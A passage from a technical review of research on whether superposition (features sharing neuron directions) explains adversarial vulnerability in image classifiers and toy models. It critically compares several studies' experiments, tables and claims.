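Only 0.45 of that movement comes from a change in the target feature itself. The remaining 1.79 comes from the other 99 features, which typically overlap with the target by 0.20 and change by just 0.09 each. An attacker who left the target feature unchanged could still move its estimate by 2. If the features' directions were perpendicular, only a real change in the target feature would move its estimate.

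Training fits the model's negative offsets to the small false signals in ordinary inputs, so a coordinated signal can exceed them.

In an image classifier, the attacker controls pixels rather than features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025), describes how the attack could build up from layer to layer. Small false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can activate further features through overlap. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they would contain faint traces of many features that have only their overlap with the target in common.

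### More superposition, more vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using toy models with different amounts of it. They used the rows of WᵀW to compute the best attack on each feature, limited each attack to a tenth of the average input length, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

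Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with 100 equally important features, 20 hidden units and a standard gradient attack. They trained 30 models on data that varied in how often each feature was present, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Sparser data led to more superposition and generally to more vulnerability.

The exception was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features as opposed pairs, which Gorton and Lewis do not explain. Before the ReLU, opposed pairs are no less vulnerable than any other even arrangement of two features per dimension, because the rows have length √2 either way. The ReLU probably causes the dip, because raising one feature in an opposed pair can only lower the estimate of the other, and the ReLU keeps that estimate from going below zero.

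Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs that the attack starts from, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they report, because sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for an attack to pass through.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. They believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition. But Elhage and colleagues had already tried adversarial training briefly and found that it reduced superposition, although eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

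The robust models were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others. If so, the number of features per dimension is only a rough guide to vulnerability, even in a model simple enough to measure exactly.

### Robust ResNets and sparse autoencoders

To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the four stages of ResNet18s trained on ImageNet. One ResNet18 was trained in the standard way and the others against perturbations of length 1, 3 or 5. At a fixed number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder has more to reconstruct when more features overlap in a layer.

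They also counted the active latents for ordinary and attacked images. If attacks work through overlap, they should activate many features at once.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The interference account predicts that a strong attack will activate many more features, as happened in the last stage, where the count rose from 126 to 351. The one-step attack hardly changed that count. If it also fooled the network on many images, then an attack can succeed without a surge in active features.

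The surge may instead occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations needs many latents to describe any unusual activation vector, whether or not overlap produced it. A useful control would be images that produce equally unusual activations but are not adversarial.

The paper also gives the layer widths as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet50. A ResNet18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. The widths may be misreported, or the networks may not have been ResNet18s. The autoencoders had eight latents per channel, so 351 active latents would be 8.6% of the dictionary at a width of 512 but only 2.1% at a width of 2,048.

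### Does better reconstruction mean less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of any other change that would lower the autoencoder's error. But a simpler representation would also lower it, even without any overlap between features. Suppose two layers have no superposition, so every feature has its own unit. On a typical image, 12 features are active at strength 1 in the first layer and 9 in the second. An autoencoder that keeps 8 latents misses 4 features in the first layer and 1 in the second, so its squared error falls from 33% of the total to 11%.

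There is some evidence from a language model that adversarial training does simplify representations in this broader sense. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued the training of GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on its word embeddings. Autoencoders reconstructed the robust version's activations with 2.65% less error. Elimadi also measured, without an autoencoder, how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the most important direction to the least. It fell off faster with stronger adversarial training, so the activations were more concentrated in a few directions.

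That measure can't detect superposition, because a layer with 768 units has at most 768 independent directions of variance no matter how many features it represents. The drop in reconstruction error may therefore come from this concentration, from reduced superposition, or from both.

A different measure suggests that adversarial training can even increase the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and calculate the number of "effective features":

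$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 effective features, whereas four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 2.6. The measure of superposition is the number of effective features, F, divided by the number of units. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of effective features. In small networks, the number as much as doubled when there were only two classes to tell apart, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as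 wide, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

These results may be compatible with the ImageNet ones. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet18 may have little spare capacity, and Bereska and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity lose features. But they did not test ImageNet, and their measure also depends on autoencoders. It measures how evenly the latents share the activation rather than how much their directions overlap, and they warn that different autoencoder training runs can give different counts for the same network. A network could also gain features and still reduce harmful interference by arranging them better. Even so, adversarial training made networks more robust while their number of effective features grew, so a fall in superposition can't explain robustness in general.

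### Controlling the overlap between classes

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem by studying the last layer, where each class score corresponds to a known direction. Just before the class scores, they inserted a layer with fewer units than classes, which forces the class directions to overlap.

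They began with an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. This lets them recompute the true label after an attack, so they can distinguish a fooled network from an input that really has changed class. The network consists of two linear steps, $h = W_e x$ and $z = W_d h$, where z holds the class scores and $w_c$, a row of $W_d$, is the direction for class c. The most effective small change for raising class k above class j is proportional to

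$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes and two hidden units. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 points halfway between them, along (1, 1)/√2. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 then doesn't change the evidence for class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both and its effects cancel. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the best attack changes the inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, −√2), so the largest change is to the evidence for class 3, even though the attack is between classes 1 and 2. An attack of the same size closes the gap between those two classes by 2 in this arrangement, compared with 1.41 in the first. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so vulnerability depends on how the classes are arranged as well as on the amount of compression.

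Standard gradient attacks found nearly the predicted changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That isn't strong evidence for the account, because in a linear network the formula simply gives the gradient that such attacks follow. The results of removing the overlap are more informative. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With more classes per unit, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

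| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Results on the artificial task also suggest why an attack made for one network sometimes works on another. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

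Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. Their results on the artificial task support this conclusion well. It is much less certain how far the conclusion applies to image classifiers.

For images, they trained vision transformers with narrow last layers of different widths. They predicted from the class directions alone how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target. For example, one perturbation meant to make a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions.

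| Units before the class scores | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap shapes the side effects of an attack when the layer is very narrow, but not that overlap is why the attack works. The last column is a more direct test, and it is evidence against overlap as the cause. Overlap fell by 80% from the narrowest layer to the widest, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

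Stevinson and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They also tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and accuracy on these images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. They argue that accuracy under attack should have risen too if narrow layers were fragile only because they reduce the network's capacity. This may rule out lost capacity as the source of the vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why the network was still so easy to fool after most of the overlap was removed.

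The vulnerability may come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control. If so, overlap between features could still explain the vulnerability, but nobody has measured that overlap.

They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. This reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A routine training choice can therefore produce the same pattern as a deliberate bottleneck. But at the weakest weight decay, which they used in their other experiments, overlap between classes predicted almost nothing about the attacks.

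In a preliminary experiment on CLIP, one layer's activations were replaced with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Attacks that had fooled the network on every image still fooled it on 98% to 99% of images when the replacement was made in three of the layers tested, and on 89% when it was made in the last. The directions that the autoencoder learned therefore preserve most of what makes the attacks work. This fits the interference account, but it would also happen if some of those directions represented fragile patterns in the data.

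### Are the missing features the non-robust ones?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account to the one based on non-robust features. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training causes a network to lose its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space.

Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and labelled 30 features "robust" and 70 "non-robust" in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, standard training dropped none. The remaining 30 features still outnumber the hidden units, so some superposition survives, but the number of features per dimension falls from 5 to 1.5.

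The match is less impressive than it looks, because Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, which makes the robust features 30 times larger. The attack can be up to a tenth as long as the average input, or about 1.3 at a sparsity of 0.8. That is more than six times the largest value a non-robust feature can have, so the attack can swamp any of them. But it is only about a quarter of a typical active robust feature, so the attack can't erase one.

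The model also has no labels and only reconstructs its inputs. A non-robust feature in the original sense is useful for predicting a label, whereas here it is just a small number. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features too small to survive the attack, which is plausible, but the design nearly guarantees it.

Elimadi also selected the range of sparsity levels, leaving out levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of training dropped most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where neither dropped any. The sweep covers the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features.

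Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the retained ones did. The calculation as printed can't show this, because it uses the 20 × 20 matrix WWᵀ, which compares hidden units. Overlaps between features are in the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. In the example of 100 evenly spread directions, WWᵀ has only zeros off its diagonal, which would indicate no interference, although the features overlap enough to more than double the effect of an attack. The formula may be a misprint, with the correct matrix used in the experiment. Even then, Elimadi rescaled the directions before comparing them, which gives a direction that training has shrunk almost to nothing the same weight as one the model uses.

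### Where the two accounts part

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, the fragile patterns are in the photographs, and any network that uses them will be vulnerable however it stores them. The weakness would instead come from how the network stores features if overlap is the cause, since a feature that is stable on its own would become fragile when it shares space with others. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature could be robust or brittle depending on how its direction relates to the directions that decide the label.

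| Test | Prediction if overlap is the cause | Prediction if non-robust features are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Store the same features in perpendicular directions | Vulnerability largely disappears | Vulnerability remains |
| Make a robust network wider | It regains lost accuracy, because it has room for more features without overlap | It still has to ignore the fragile patterns, so some accuracy stays lost |
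| Try an attack on a second network | It works if both networks arrange their features alike | It works if both networks have learned the same patterns |
| Search a standard network for better directions | Readable features appear | Some important features remain unreadable |

The shifted-label experiment is the hardest result to explain by interference, because its perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of the target class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But a new network would learn nothing about real frogs from a combination that only overlaps with "frog" inside another network. For the new network to learn about frogs, the combination would have to be more common in photographs of frogs than in other photographs, which would make it a non-robust feature.

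Nakkiran's attacks, which rarely fooled any network but their target, are easier for the interference account to explain. An attack that exploits one network's particular arrangement of features should rarely transfer to others, as in the artificial task, where the transfer rate was 5%. Both mechanisms could therefore operate in the same network, with shared patterns causing the attacks that transfer and accidental overlaps causing many of those that don't.

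Ilyas and colleagues produced partly robust networks by filtering the training images, but this result doesn't show which account is correct. Images with fewer useful patterns also give a network fewer features to store, so superposition might fall as well.

Gorton and Lewis also expect less superposition to produce units with a single meaning, which would explain why robust networks look more interpretable. This idea gets little support from the tests in which people learned from photographs what a robust ResNet-50's units respond to.

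The first test in the table would be the most decisive, but no one has run it on every layer of an image classifier. Bereska and colleagues propose a version in which researchers would limit superposition directly by changing the architecture, then measure whether the network becomes harder to fool.
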